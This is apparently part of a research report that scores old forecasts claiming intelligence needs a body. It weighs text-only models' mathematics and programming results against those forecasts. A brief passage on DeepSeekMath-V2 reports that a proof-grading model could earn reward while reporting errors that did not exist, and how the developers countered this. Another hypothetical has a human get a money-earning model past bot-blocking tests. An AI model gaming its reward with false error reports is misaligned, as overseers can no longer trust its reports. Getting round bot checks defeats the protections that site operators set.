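Living authors can make their own claims scorable. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, argues that continued scaling alone cannot produce general intelligence, and makes five predictions, each specifying a family of benchmarks and a result that would count against it. Tan and Jaiswal's claim in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment* (2023) is harder to score. They argued that general intelligence requires embodiment, but also that there is no accepted test for general intelligence, so whether a system has it is a subjective judgement. They expected that most "discerning" AI researchers would not be fully convinced that a system had it until the system had controlled a robot successfully in uncontrolled settings for an extended period. A survey could test this,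 but researchers who were convinced sooner could be dismissed as not discerning.

### Two readings of general intelligence

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "general". On the narrow reading, general intelligence is human-level ability across the tasks people can do through text or a computer. The wide reading adds physical tasks.

Both readings need a standard of comparison, and a fair one is an ordinary adult who has learned the task. Papert's complaint about Dreyfus's horse-race example applies here, since a standard of never making mistakes would disqualify people too. "Across" has to mean every broad kind of task, not every single task, because no person can do them all. An isolated error is therefore unimportant, but a consistent weakness in one broad area, such as reasoning about objects described in words, would mean the system had not yet qualified.

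Tan and Jaiswal defend something close to the wide reading. They consider the objection that walking and grasping belong to robotics, while general intelligence is about learning, planning and reasoning. They reply that the same argument could exclude vision and language too, until only abstract planning was left, and that symbolic AI had already shown how much such abstractions leave out. They add that planning itself depends on physical facts, since a route is feasible only if the robot fits under the ceiling and the floor can bear its weight.

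This is a good reason to test planning on realistic problems, but a weaker reason to require the machine to carry out the plan itself, since an architect can work out floor loads from a drawing. Someone who becomes paralysed can no longer do most physical tasks, but we don't conclude that they have lost general intelligence. Still, the wide reading matters to people who hope for general-purpose robots or fear for manual jobs, and Brooks plainly had everyday physical activity in mind. Both readings are reasonable, so each forecast should be judged on both.

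The wide reading can easily make a necessity claim trivial. A machine without arms can't clear a table, however intelligent it is. The interesting question is whether a machine that learned without a body could use one if given one.

### Five verdicts

A forecast has *held* if what it predicted came true as worded, and on time if it had a date. It is *standing* if nothing has contradicted it so far, which is the best possible verdict for a claim that something is necessary or will never happen. It has *failed* if someone has produced a counterexample or the deadline has passed without the predicted event. It has *partly failed* if the evidence refutes some but not all of its claims, or one of two fair readings. A forecast that a machine will never do something is still standing, not partly failed, if a machine has only come close to doing it.

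Some forecasts *cannot be scored*, because no observation would count against them or because competent judges can't agree on their meaning. Pfeifer and Bongard's claim is one of these to the extent that it rests on their decision to call only physical agents intelligent.

### Brooks's hypothesis as an example

The wording to score is Brooks's 1990 statement of his physical grounding hypothesis. In the same passage, he reported that once researchers commit to grounding, the need for traditional symbolic representations "soon fades entirely". This claim is about what happens under his own approach, so it needs a separate score.

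Brooks used the word "necessary", so the hypothesis is a necessity claim. One could argue that he meant it only as a basis for research, as he described it a few lines later. But he could have advised researchers to build robots first without saying that an intelligent system needs grounding.

Scoring Brooks's hypothesis requires definitions of "intelligent" and "grounded." "Intelligent" is fairly read as generally intelligent, since Brooks called general-purpose human-level intelligence the field's holy grail. If it meant good at one hard task, chess programs would have refuted him before he published. His conditions for "grounded" were strict: all knowledge comes from sensors, all goals become physical action, and typing doesn't count. A defender therefore can't save the hypothesis by arguing that a model is grounded because people with bodies wrote its training text. These conditions are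 particular to Brooks. Tan and Jaiswal count a body in a virtual environment as embodiment, so a machine trained in a simulator could refute Brooks's hypothesis without refuting their claim.

The hypothesis now becomes two statements:

- **Narrow reading:** No system that acquired its knowledge without physical sensors and actuators will match people across the tasks that they can do through text or a computer.
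- **Wide reading:** No system that acquired its knowledge in this way will match people across those tasks and physical tasks as well, even after engineers connect it to a capable robot and give it as much practice as a person needs to learn to operate a machine by remote control.

The system is allowed some practice because even a person would do badly without any. Allowing years of robot training would also be unfair, because the system would then have acquired the experience that Brooks said it needed.

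One system that meets the description would make the hypothesis fail on that reading. Neither a successful robot that learned everything through its sensors nor a superhuman specialist in one field would change the verdict. If the hypothesis fails on the narrow reading but not on the wide one, the overall verdict is "partly failed".

### Why these forecasts have no Brier score

The usual way to score forecasts with probabilities is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

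(*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the probability that the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the prediction came true and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Someone who always says 50 percent gets 0.25. Scorers average the scores over many questions. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the leading models of late 2025, averaged 0.134 on Bosse and colleagues' questions.

The average is necessary because a single outcome is little evidence of whether a probability was sensible. Suppose that each of a set of events has a 70 percent chance of happening. A forecaster who says 70 percent each time can expect a score of 0.21, and one who says 60 percent can expect 0.22. If the events are independent, it takes about 340 of them before this gap is twice its standard error, and the critics of disembodied AI left perhaps a dozen forecasts in total.

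They also gave no value for *p*, so the scorer would have to supply one. If we suppose that the author of a failed "never" was 95 percent sure, the score is 0.95², or about 0.90. If we suppose 70 percent, it is 0.49. The forecast is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from our guess.

A dispute over an older set of forecasts depended on this kind of guess. Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, describes a 2002 paper that judged about 45 percent of the forecasts in Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's book *The Year 2000* to be accurate. Karnofsky's colleague Luke Muehlhauser read Kahn and Wiener as 90 to 95 percent sure, and so concluded that they had been grossly overconfident. Karnofsky preferred to separate whether they were overconfident from whether they could make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of being right. Assigning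 95 percent to every forecast would give them a Brier score of about 0.50, twice as bad as always saying 50 percent, while assigning 70 percent would give about 0.31.

Another problem is that an undated prediction of "never" has no outcome until it fails, so an average score could include only failed predictions. Spicer, in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, also considers the Brier score inappropriate for old predictions of this sort and uses plain grades instead.

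### How earlier scorers chose and judged forecasts

A scorer can decide the result in advance by choosing whom to score. In *Whose track record of AI predictions would you like to see*, a 2025 online discussion, one commenter admitted being tempted to name Gary Marcus, a critic of language models, only because Marcus disagreed with the commenter and would probably look bad. Karnofsky tried to avoid this by picking Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of science fiction, who are famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions. He asked Arb Research, a small research firm, to score only their nonfiction.

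Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the nonfiction of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein, and extracted every prediction about technology it could find. It graded each prediction as right, wrong, ambiguous or a near miss, and separately rated its difficulty from 1 to 5 by how far it departed from conventional wisdom. Among predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead, excluding ambiguous ones and near misses, Asimov got 44 percent right, Clarke 47 percent and Heinlein 32 percent. Asimov and Clarke did slightly better on the hardest predictions than on the rest, while Heinlein got 1 of the hardest right and 16 wrong.

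Luu (2022), in *Futurist predictions*, objected that near misses should count as wrong. If we count everything in Arb's middle category as wrong, the figures fall to 35, 40 and 28 percent, though this is too harsh because some of those predictions were ambiguous. Luu also found that Arb had marked as right a statement that something "may well" happen, which nothing could have proved wrong. Readers also thought Arb was sometimes too strict. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel would come much sooner than fifty years from then. Arb marked this wrong, but a commenter on Karnofsky's post understandably disagreed, since people reached orbit in 1961.

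Careful selection matters for Dreyfus too, because someone who scored only his remark about chess, his most famous miss, would think he got everything wrong. Armstrong and colleagues assessed the whole of *Alchemy and AI*, his 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation. They credited him with predicting that the optimism of the time would fade, and with seeing how much trouble computers would have with ambiguous language and context. They found that he went wrong mainly by pushing his claims to extremes, as when he wrote that the boundary of what computers could do "may be near" and that nothing could then be done directly towards building intelligent machines. By 2014 digital computers had beaten every human at chess and won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Dreyfus later said that he had never called such achievements impossible, but Armstrong and colleagues chose not to take this into account.

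### Judges, and the same rules for everyone

People are poor judges of their own forecasts. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who made many predictions in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, commissioned reviews that credited him with 102 correct out of 108, or 127 out of 147. Armstrong and colleagues split his predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and gave them in random order to nine volunteers, who made 531 assessments. They called 42 percent true or weakly true and 46 percent false or weakly false, and could not classify the rest. *Assessing Kurzweil* gives their instructions, which were to judge only accuracy and not to penalise a prediction for seeming obvious in hindsight.

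Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did worse. Slashdot reported that 34 volunteers assessed 105 statements, and that 12 percent of their 3,078 assessments were "true" and 52 percent "false". Luu pointed out that these percentages pool all the votes, even though judges chose which statements to grade. If we instead average the grades for each statement, only 3 of the 105 round to "true". But averaging biases grades towards the middle, and only 32 statements round to "false". With a dozen forecasts, we can avoid this problem by publishing the verdict on each one.

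More judges help only if they don't all make the same mistakes. Bosse and colleagues used three AI agents running on the same model to settle each question, and a fourth running on a different model to break ties. Two of the three had identical instructions and disagreed with each other 70 times, while each disagreed with the third about 100 times. The three agents would not have annulled any questions, and all five annulments came from the fourth. The judges for the forecasts about bodies should therefore include both people who believe that intelligence needs a body and people who doubt it, and every judge must be free to answer that a claim cannot be scored.

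Forecasters can also avoid being proved wrong by changing the terms of their forecasts. Paul Ehrlich opened his 1968 book *The Population Bomb* by predicting that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Luu notes that Ehrlich later changed this to the "1970s and 1980s", then denied having made predictions. Critics of AI do something similar if they call a task a mark of intelligence only until a machine can do it, as do enthusiasts who lower the standard for general intelligence to whatever current models can do.

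Scorers make mistakes as well. Armstrong and colleagues reported that experts' dates for human-level AI were as scattered as non-experts' dates. AI Impacts' *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* traced this to a label that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than whether its author was an expert. Brooks and Moravec each appeared in both groups. Other people could find the error because they had access to the data. Arb went further by offering readers five dollars for each spreadsheet cell they got it to correct.

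The opposing camp's predictions need to be scored the same way. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth summer project, which gave AI its name, came from leading experts who thought that ten people could make a significant advance in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language. Armstrong and colleagues judged its predictions very wrong, and observed that in 1955 any reasonable person would have trusted these experts over an outsider like Dreyfus. They added that nobody had completed the proposal's tasks even by 2014. Part of that remark is out of date, because machines now use language well, but the experts still missed their deadline by more than half a century. The proposal also conjectured, without giving a date, that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. That conjecture counts as standing, just as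 an undated claim from Dreyfus or Brooks would if nobody had yet refuted it.

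## Choosing which systems count as having no body

A counterexample to Brooks's physical grounding hypothesis has to be a system that acquired its knowledge without physical sensors and actuators. Current AI systems meet this condition to different degrees. Some have learned only from text, while others have also learned from photographs, worked on a computer or moved a robot's arm. A text-only model can therefore refute a forecast with an achievement that would prove very little if a robot managed it.

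This report does not count the computers a model runs on as its body. In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026), Marcus Ma and Shrikanth Narayanan consider the objection that every model has a body because it runs on physical hardware. They reply that engineers can move a program to different hardware and it will still compute the same results. That reply is enough here, because none of the forecasters thought symbolic AI's problem was a lack of hardware.

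### Four kinds of system

A text-only model is the strictest test. It has never received a signal from a camera, a microphone or a motor, so anything it can do is possible for a system without its own senses or body.

A multimodal model has also learned from images, sound or video, but has no body to act with. Its success counts against anyone who thinks intelligence requires movement, including Dreyfus, whose example was feeling silk. Brooks's view is easier to defend. A camera is a physical sensor, so his defenders could argue that the model got part of its knowledge in the way he required, even though the sensors were not its own.

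A software agent acts through computer tools and sees the results, as Etzioni proposed in *Intelligence without Robots*. If such an agent matches people at computer work, it didn't need to act on physical objects. But it still acted on something and observed what happened, so its success can't refute a forecaster who said only that AI would need to do that.

Models that control robots are useful for the wide reading of general intelligence only if they learned without a robot. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) discusses SayCan, in which a language model breaks a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot. The language model had not learned from the robot's successes or failures. Google, by contrast, trained its Gemini Robotics models on records of movement as well as on images and language, as Coelho Mollo and Millière noted in a later post for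 the Brains Blog. These models have sensorimotor experience, so their success can't show that such experience is unnecessary.

| System | What its success can show | What its success leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only model | A system needs no senses or body of its own | Whether the people who wrote the text needed bodies |
| Multimodal model | A system needs no body that acts | Whether it needs something like sight or hearing |
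| Software agent | A system needn't act on physical objects | Whether it must act on something |
| Robot with a model that learned without robot data | A system can learn without a body and then use one | How much of the work the robot's other software did |
| Robot with a model trained on robot data | Robots can do the task | Whether the model needed the robot data |

Failures are harder to interpret than successes. A text-only model may fail because it is too small or poorly trained. If adding images fixes the failure, the model needed images, but we still don't know whether it needed a body.

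### Which strong models learned from text alone

The clearest examples of systems with no body come from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model that accepts and produces only text. DeepSeek made R1 by applying reinforcement learning to a base model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. Its successor V3.2, released in December 2025, also accepts and produces only text, and a variant of it reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. OpenAI also trained its two gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, on text alone.

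The leading models of 2026, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are not text-only. Google has trained its Gemini models on text, images, audio and video together since the first version in 2023. OpenAI did much the same with GPT-4o in 2024, and Anthropic's Claude models have accepted images since that year. If only these companies' newest models can do a task, their success is evidence that the task doesn't require a body, but not that a system could learn it from text alone.

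Companies also say little about how they train their models, which can make a famous model a poor test case. GPT-4 had a text-only version and one that also took images, and in 2023 Coelho Mollo and Millière could only guess how OpenAI had built the second. DeepSeek's models aren't entirely free of the influence of images either, because web pages now contain text by other models, some of which had learned from images, but a description of a picture is still text, whether a person or a program wrote it.

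### Whether the forecasts cover trained networks

Most of the critics were attacking symbols and rules that programmers had written by hand. A defender of the forecasts could therefore say that they don't cover language models, which are trained neural networks.

In a footnote to his 1990 paper, Brooks wrote that what he was discussing was "completely unrelated" to neural networks. Yet in the same paper he dismissed typed input and output as not physically grounded, and made no exception for networks. The two remarks are compatible if the footnote was about his method. His robots ran on networks of very simple machines wired together by hand, which readers could easily have confused with networks that learn. But his hypothesis concerns any intelligent system, so it covers language models.

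Some of Brooks's reasons for it don't apply to trained networks, though. He complained that symbolic AI relied on perception to supply a ready-made description of the world in terms of named things. In a standard puzzle about a monkey trying to reach some bananas, the description consisted of boxes, bananas and which things were above others. Brooks pointed out that a robot deciding whether the bananas were rotten might need a quite different description. This is a good objection to a fixed list of symbols, but a trained network forms its own internal representations, which can include whatever helped it during training.

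Harnad's 1990 argument was about symbol systems, and Coelho Mollo and Millière read it as applying only to symbolic AI. They thought a similar problem arises for networks, which calculate with vectors (lists of numbers), and named it the vector grounding problem. Harnad replied on his blog in *Vector Grounding?* (2023) that vector algebra uses symbols too. Their shapes are arbitrary, and a computer can manipulate them without understanding what, if anything, they mean.

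The rule against using an author's later clarifications applies even when they make the forecast bolder. So Harnad's claim that language models are ungrounded is a new claim dated 2023, and his 1990 remark about symbolic AI still doesn't cover them. Dreyfus's 1967 and 1992 statements cover language models, but his 1972 argument doesn't.

### The objection that text is borrowed experience

A better reply from defenders of the forecasts is that no language model is a fair test, because it benefits from the experience of the people who wrote its training text without having any of its own.

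Harnad (2025), in *Language writ large*, gives the most developed version of this argument, in the form of a conversation with GPT-4. He names the two steps of his 1990 proposal, in which a learner picks up some words through the senses and then learns the rest from descriptions that use those words. His example is a person shipwrecked on an island where the only food is mushrooms, some of them poisonous. The person could find out which are edible by trying them, which is direct sensorimotor grounding, or more safely by getting a description from someone who already knows, which is indirect verbal grounding.

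Harnad and his colleagues estimated how many words a person would have to learn directly, rather than from definitions. They treated a dictionary as a graph, with a point for each content word (roughly, nouns, verbs and adjectives) and an arrow from each defining word to the word it defines. Circular definitions appear as loops. They looked for the smallest set of words whose removal breaks every loop, which mathematicians call a minimum feedback vertex set. Someone who knows those words can work out all the others from definitions. There are many such sets, each containing only about 1,000 words. Harnad warned that children probably don't learn from such a minimal list, and that people learn far more words directly than they need to.

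On this account a language model has grounded none of the 1,000 words, so it has no indirect grounding either. It can still explain a new word to a person, because the person supplies the grounding. People learn from textbooks in the same way, although a textbook understands nothing. Harnad calls the words of a dictionary "parasitic" on the grounding of the people who compiled it, and a model's words parasitic on the grounding of the people who wrote its training text.

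This leaves the question of why the models are so good. Harnad admitted that they "do so much better than we would have expected", and that nobody could honestly claim not to be surprised. He offered some hunches about what he called benign biases, patterns in a very large body of text that narrow down what a model is likely to say:

- The sentence "the cat is on the mat" looks nothing like a cat on a mat, but the overall pattern of what people say and don't say may resemble the world in ways that show up only in an enormous amount of text.
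- When people learn a difficult category, such as cancerous cells, its members come to look slightly more alike and non-members slightly more different. Neural networks show a similar effect in their internal representations, and this may partly make up for the lack of senses.
- Noam Chomsky has suggested that certain sentences never occur because nobody could think them. If so, text written by people carries traces of the limits of human thought, and a model can pick these up.

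Harnad thought that such biases could help explain a model's performance but could not connect its words to anything other than more words. He presented them as conjectures and did not test them. They also complicate forecasts of failure, because if text has this much structure, a machine without a body has more to learn from than the Chinese dictionary example suggests.

### Can a text-only model be grounded?

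Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that models depend on other people's experience but argue that their internal states can still refer to things in the world. They call this referential grounding and distinguish it from sensorimotor grounding, which links a word to a system's own representations of sights, sounds and movements. Linking one representation to another doesn't explain how either comes to refer to anything outside the system.

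To show the difference, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an implant that records everything a person sees, hears and does. Engineers fit it to millions of people at birth and train a network to predict how the recordings continue. The network's words would be linked to sights and movements of every kind, giving it as much sensorimotor grounding as anyone could want. Yet it would never have touched anything, and all its experience would be secondhand, like a text-only model's. The recordings would contain much more information about the world than text does, but they see this as a difference of degree.

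They set two conditions for referential grounding. First, a system's internal state must carry information about something, as smoke carries information about fire. Second, the system must have acquired that state through learning or selection because the information was useful. The second condition makes error possible, which it isn't for smoke. Certain cells in the visual part of the brain evolved to detect edges, so it is an error when one of them fires and there is no edge.

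Text meets the first condition indirectly, because the world influenced the people who wrote it. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare the model to someone who has never been near enriched uranium but can talk about it because they learned the word from others. For the second condition, they rely mainly on the later stage of training, in which people rate a model's answers, partly for truthfulness. Whether an answer is true depends on the world, not just on which word usually comes next. The weak point is that raters can reward only what they believe to be true.

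*The Vector Grounding Problem* concludes that neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient for this kind of grounding. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, fails the paper's test because its training didn't reward it for being right about the world, but a text-only chatbot may pass. The peer-reviewed version (2026) keeps the claim that language models can meet both conditions without images or a body.

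Harnad objected in *Vector Grounding?* that Coelho Mollo and Millière were talking about something other than what he had meant. For him, what connects "apple" to apples is the ability to recognise and handle them. He also has a point about uranium, since someone who has never seen any has at least handled metal and can build on that. Coelho Mollo and Millière later acknowledged that a model differs substantially from the biological case because it depends completely on people. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees with them that referential grounding is the relevant kind, but thinks they have not solved the problem.

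None of this settles what a model will be able to do. Coelho Mollo and Millière explicitly leave aside whether models understand anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks whether models could succeed just as well without referential grounding. If they can, someone could accept everything Harnad says about meaning and still expect a text-only model to match people at any task done through text.

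### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan make a claim about ability. They call a system intelligent if it has motivation, can predict, understands cause and effect, and learns from experience. They chose these four properties to cover five established definitions of intelligence, and argue that none requires presence in the physical world.

They argue that motivation, understanding causes and learning from experience require grounding, but prediction doesn't, since language models predict text extremely well from its statistics alone. A system has motivation only if something outside its symbols makes some states better than others. To understand causes, it has to act and see what changes. To learn from experience, it needs feedback on whether it did well. But a digital environment with consistent rules can supply all of this, as it does for programs that learn chess and Go by trial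 and error.

Ma and Narayanan's example is a language model that has to earn a certain amount of money online in a fixed time. It looks for work it can sell, such as fixing code, compares what each method earns, and does more of whatever pays best. A cooperative human transfers the money, handles identity verification and gets past tests meant to block bots. Ma and Narayanan stipulate that all the ideas must come from the model, but the human still provides a legal identity and occasionally a body. The planning is therefore a better example of what a system with no body can do than the whole job is.

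Their conclusion also depends partly on how they define intelligence. They concede that a body may be necessary for physical intuition, but reply that intelligence doesn't require it. This is reasonable if intelligence is defined narrowly, but Brooks, who wanted machines to do what people do all day, would have rejected it. They take no position on whether text alone can ground meaning, so their argument better supports using software agents as a test case than using text-only models.

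Ma and Narayanan expected artificial intelligence to arise first in systems with bodies anyway, because a rich and consistent digital environment is hard to build. So far the most generally capable systems have come from text, images and computer tools, and robots are some way behind.

### Whether the objection rescues the forecasts

Even if borrowed experience fully explains why language models succeed, a forecast that they would not succeed is still wrong. Suppose someone predicts that nobody can cross a desert without carrying water, and a traveller crosses it by drinking from wells that other people dug. The wells explain the crossing, but the prediction has failed. A prediction that nobody can cross without water would not have failed.

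The old forecasts were that a system would need a body of its own. Brooks required a system to get all its knowledge through its own sensors. Dreyfus and Harnad both considered learners with access to other people's words, Dreyfus in the case of Madeleine's books and Harnad in the case of the Chinese dictionary. Neither thought the words would be enough.

In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller predicted failure from a lack of experience. In their thought experiment, as Coelho Mollo and Millière describe it, a very clever octopus taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns the statistical patterns in the messages. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail when asked about things it had never perceived, such as how to build a coconut catapult. By 2023 language models often gave plausible answers to such questions. If the same premise can be used to predict failure beforehand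 and explain success afterwards, we can't learn much from it about what a machine will do.

The objection does support a weaker claim, that somebody must have a body before a machine can become generally intelligent. A counterexample would have to reach general intelligence without any human data, which rules out current language models because they all learned from human writing. Programs that taught themselves chess and Go come slightly closer, but they mastered only those games, and people gave them the rules. The weaker claim therefore has not been refuted, but it doesn't prevent anyone from building AI, because there is already plenty of human writing to learn from.

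A text-only model's second-hand knowledge of the physical world should also have gaps. People rarely write down what everyone already knows from handling objects, so the model should be worse at questions about how objects behave than at questions about law or algebra.

Harnad has made a riskier prediction about robots. In *Can ChatGPT Be Grounded Top-Down?*, another of his published exchanges with the chatbot, a colleague suggests connecting a language model to a robot so that it could link its words to things it can see and touch. Harnad predicted that this wouldn't help until the robot had learned, by its own trial and error, what to do with enough kinds of things to ground about 1,000 words, and that before then "you may as well throw out the LLM". Robot builders can test this by comparing robots with and without a language model.

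## Scoring the forecast that reasoning must be built on perception and movement

Brooks based his argument for building robots first partly on the history of life. If the 3.5 billion years since the first cells are scaled to one calendar year, his dates put the first vertebrates in early November and the first humans at about 5:45 p.m. on 31 December. Agriculture, which Brooks dated to 19,000 years ago, begins less than three minutes before midnight. Writing appears in the last 45 seconds, and expert knowledge in the last two or three. Archaeologists now date the first farming to nearer 12,000 years ago, but the proportions hardly change.

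Brooks inferred from these dates that reason, language and expertise are "rather simple" once a creature can sense and move. He built his robots in the same order, and the survey *Intelligence without Representation* quotes a description of the method as "a very approximate hand waving model of evolution".

### Difficulty and order

The argument conflates the claim that perception and movement are harder to build than reasoning with the claim that they have to be built first. Moravec more or less accepted the first claim but not the second.

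The time an ability took to evolve is a rough measure of its difficulty. By Brooks's dates, five-sixths of the history of life had passed before the first vertebrates appeared. Some single cells can sense and swim, but much of that time must have gone into the chemistry of staying alive, which no robot needs. Even counting only from the first vertebrates, though, animals with backbones have been evolving for about 220 times as long as humans have. That fits Moravec's paradox, and the claim about difficulty holds up reasonably well.

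The claim about order doesn't follow from the short human period. That period suggests that reasoning is easy to add to a creature that can already see, move and feed itself. It isn't evidence about how hard it is to build reasoning alone, because reasoning never evolved that way. An animal that could reason but couldn't find food would have died before leaving descendants. Engineers can try to build reasoning alone, since they supply the power and the machine doesn't have to survive by itself. For Brooks to be right about the order, this would have to be hopelessly hard, and his only other evidence was that robots built on symbols worked worse than his own.

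The forecast to score is that a system must learn to sense and move in the physical world before it can match people at the reasoning they do through text or a computer. A system that is good at only one narrow task can't refute it. Brooks listed "problem solving behavior, language, expert knowledge and application, and reason" as the abilities that come late and easily, and a fair test should cover a good part of that list.

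Hard expert problems are the right test of the claim about order, because it implies that expert reasoning is out of reach without a body. Brooks might have objected that Olympiad problems are too obscure. He coined the word "puzzlitis" for the habit of proving that a system is general by having it solve the most obscure case in its field, and he thought such puzzles make a robot more complex for the sake of situations that hardly ever arise. But he was criticizing the way people design robots. He also remarked that nobody complains when a medical expert system can't climb a mountain, and by the same reasoning a program that proves theorems shouldn't be marked down for being unable to walk.

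### Mathematics from text alone

The cleanest test is a text-only model, and the best documented one in mathematics is a descendant of DeepSeek's V3.2. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained it to write proofs in ordinary mathematical prose.

Shao and colleagues began with a verifier, a model that grades proofs. They collected 17,503 contest problems, had an earlier model write proofs for them, and asked mathematicians to grade a sample. A complete proof got 1, a sound one with small gaps got 0.5, and one with a fatal error got 0. The verifier's reward was 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|, where *s* was the expert's grade and *s*′ was the verifier's. But the verifier could still get full reward for giving a bad proof the right grade while reporting errors that didn't exist. So they trained another model to check whether the reported errors were real, and multiplied the reward by that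 model's score.

They then used the verifier to train a proof writer. Its reward gave a weight of 0.76 to the quality of the proof and 0.24 to an honest assessment of its own work, so that admitting a gap scored higher than hiding one. In the last two rounds of training, the models did all the grading. The training used no pictures or formal proof-checking software. Apart from the experts' early grades, the system learned from text and from other models' judgements of text.

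For the hardest problems, the system wrote 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times, used the criticisms to revise the best, and repeated this for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians then graded the winning proofs. The model solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. On the 2024 Putnam competition for North American undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, and the best human score that year was 90.

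Solutions to the Putnam problems had been online for most of a year, so the training text may have included some of them. The Olympiad took place only four months before the paper appeared, which makes it better evidence. The graders worked with DeepSeek and were not the competitions' own judges. Students also get only a few hours and one attempt, not 64 parallel drafts. These caveats matter mainly for whether the model is a better mathematician than the students, and much less for whether a system with no senses can do this kind of reasoning at all.

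If reasoning must be built on perception and movement, a model that has never seen or moved through space should be weakest at geometry. Shao and colleagues compared their model with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both trained on images, on 91 problems at the level of a Chinese national contest. Their model did better in all five branches, including on the 24 geometry problems. But they graded the answers with the same verifier they had trained the model to satisfy, so the size of its lead means little. The Olympiad provides more reliable evidence, because human graders accepted the model's solution to the geometry problem, which was about two intersecting circles. The problem it missed was about covering a grid with rectangular tiles. The systems that Google and OpenAI ran on the same Olympiad also missed that problem, as did nearly all the human contestants, so the miss is weak evidence of poor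 spatial imagination.

### Programming

DeepSeek kept its main models text-only through the V4 series. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, the strongest version ranked 23rd among human competitors on Codeforces, a website that runs timed programming contests. Contestants solve unfamiliar algorithmic problems, and the site runs each program against hidden test cases. DeepSeek also judged V4 level with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in such contests.

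The next release, described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), no longer fits the test because it learned from images as well as text from the start of its training. Its Codeforces rating was 3471, against 3348 for V4-Pro. By the usual formula for such ratings, a 123-point gap means the stronger player finishes ahead about two times in three. DeepSeek changed the model's design and most of its data at the same time, so nobody can tell whether the images helped. Either way, the text-only model was already far better than the ordinary trained adult who serves as the standard.

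Much real programming is less tidy than contest problems. DeepSeek acknowledged that V4 still trailed the leading closed models on longer jobs, in which a model works as a software agent on a computer. Those models have learned from images, but their developers also have more money and computing power, so the gap is weak evidence that sight helps. It provides no evidence about bodies, because the closed models don't have them.

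### Problems that nobody had solved

Contest problems have known answers and are chosen so that a talented student can solve them in an afternoon. Success on open problems is harder to explain as the result of practice on similar exercises. The systems discussed from here on are the most capable ones of 2026. They have generally learned from images as well as text, so their results no longer test whether text alone is enough.

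In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives slightly more than *n* pairs, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, so that the number grows no faster than *n* to a power that approaches 1. The model found arrangements with at least *n*^(1+δ) such pairs, for some fixed δ above zero and infinitely many *n*. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (The Decoder, 2026). The problem concerns the arrangement of points in space, and people who could see and draw had failed to settle it for eighty years.

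The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the seven Millennium Prize problems asks whether their solutions can break down. In September OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that they can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, with speeds becoming infinite. Live Science (2026), in *Why would you ruin your career?*, reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster believes OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, but OpenAI denies this. If he is right, the agents completed a human idea, but doing so still took very advanced reasoning.

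In October OpenAI released manuscripts reporting solutions or progress on 372 problems. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on the best known approximation is impractical. Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, notes that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model therefore solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven of these problems, which specialists had failed to solve, with hardly any human guidance.

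The most famous result followed on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's Claude models. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for large enough *s* is the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

and which mathematicians extend to nearly all complex numbers. Apart from some easily found zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, Riemann proposed in 1859 that every zero has real part exactly 1/2. If so, the number of primes up to *x* never strays further from a known smooth curve than a constant times √*x* · ln *x*.

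Alpöge published the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The proof was 17 million lines long, and Williams thought this was probably more Lean code than people had ever written (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The next day, volunteers published their checks in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). They confirmed that the final theorem exactly matched the Riemann hypothesis as number theorists had already stated it in Lean's standard library, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Rubinstein reported a separate check of all 175,187 files, which found no errors and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

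Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, pointed out that Alpöge had guided the work for months, and doubted that current AI could have done it alone. An earlier attempt, which Anthropic described in August, gives that doubt some support. Claude failed to prove the hypothesis when asked, though it found a different result about the zeta function along the way. Alpöge, who has a body, worked on the Riemann proof with Claude, so I would not rest the verdict on it. The Erdős disproof and the October results needed much less from people, and they support the same verdict.

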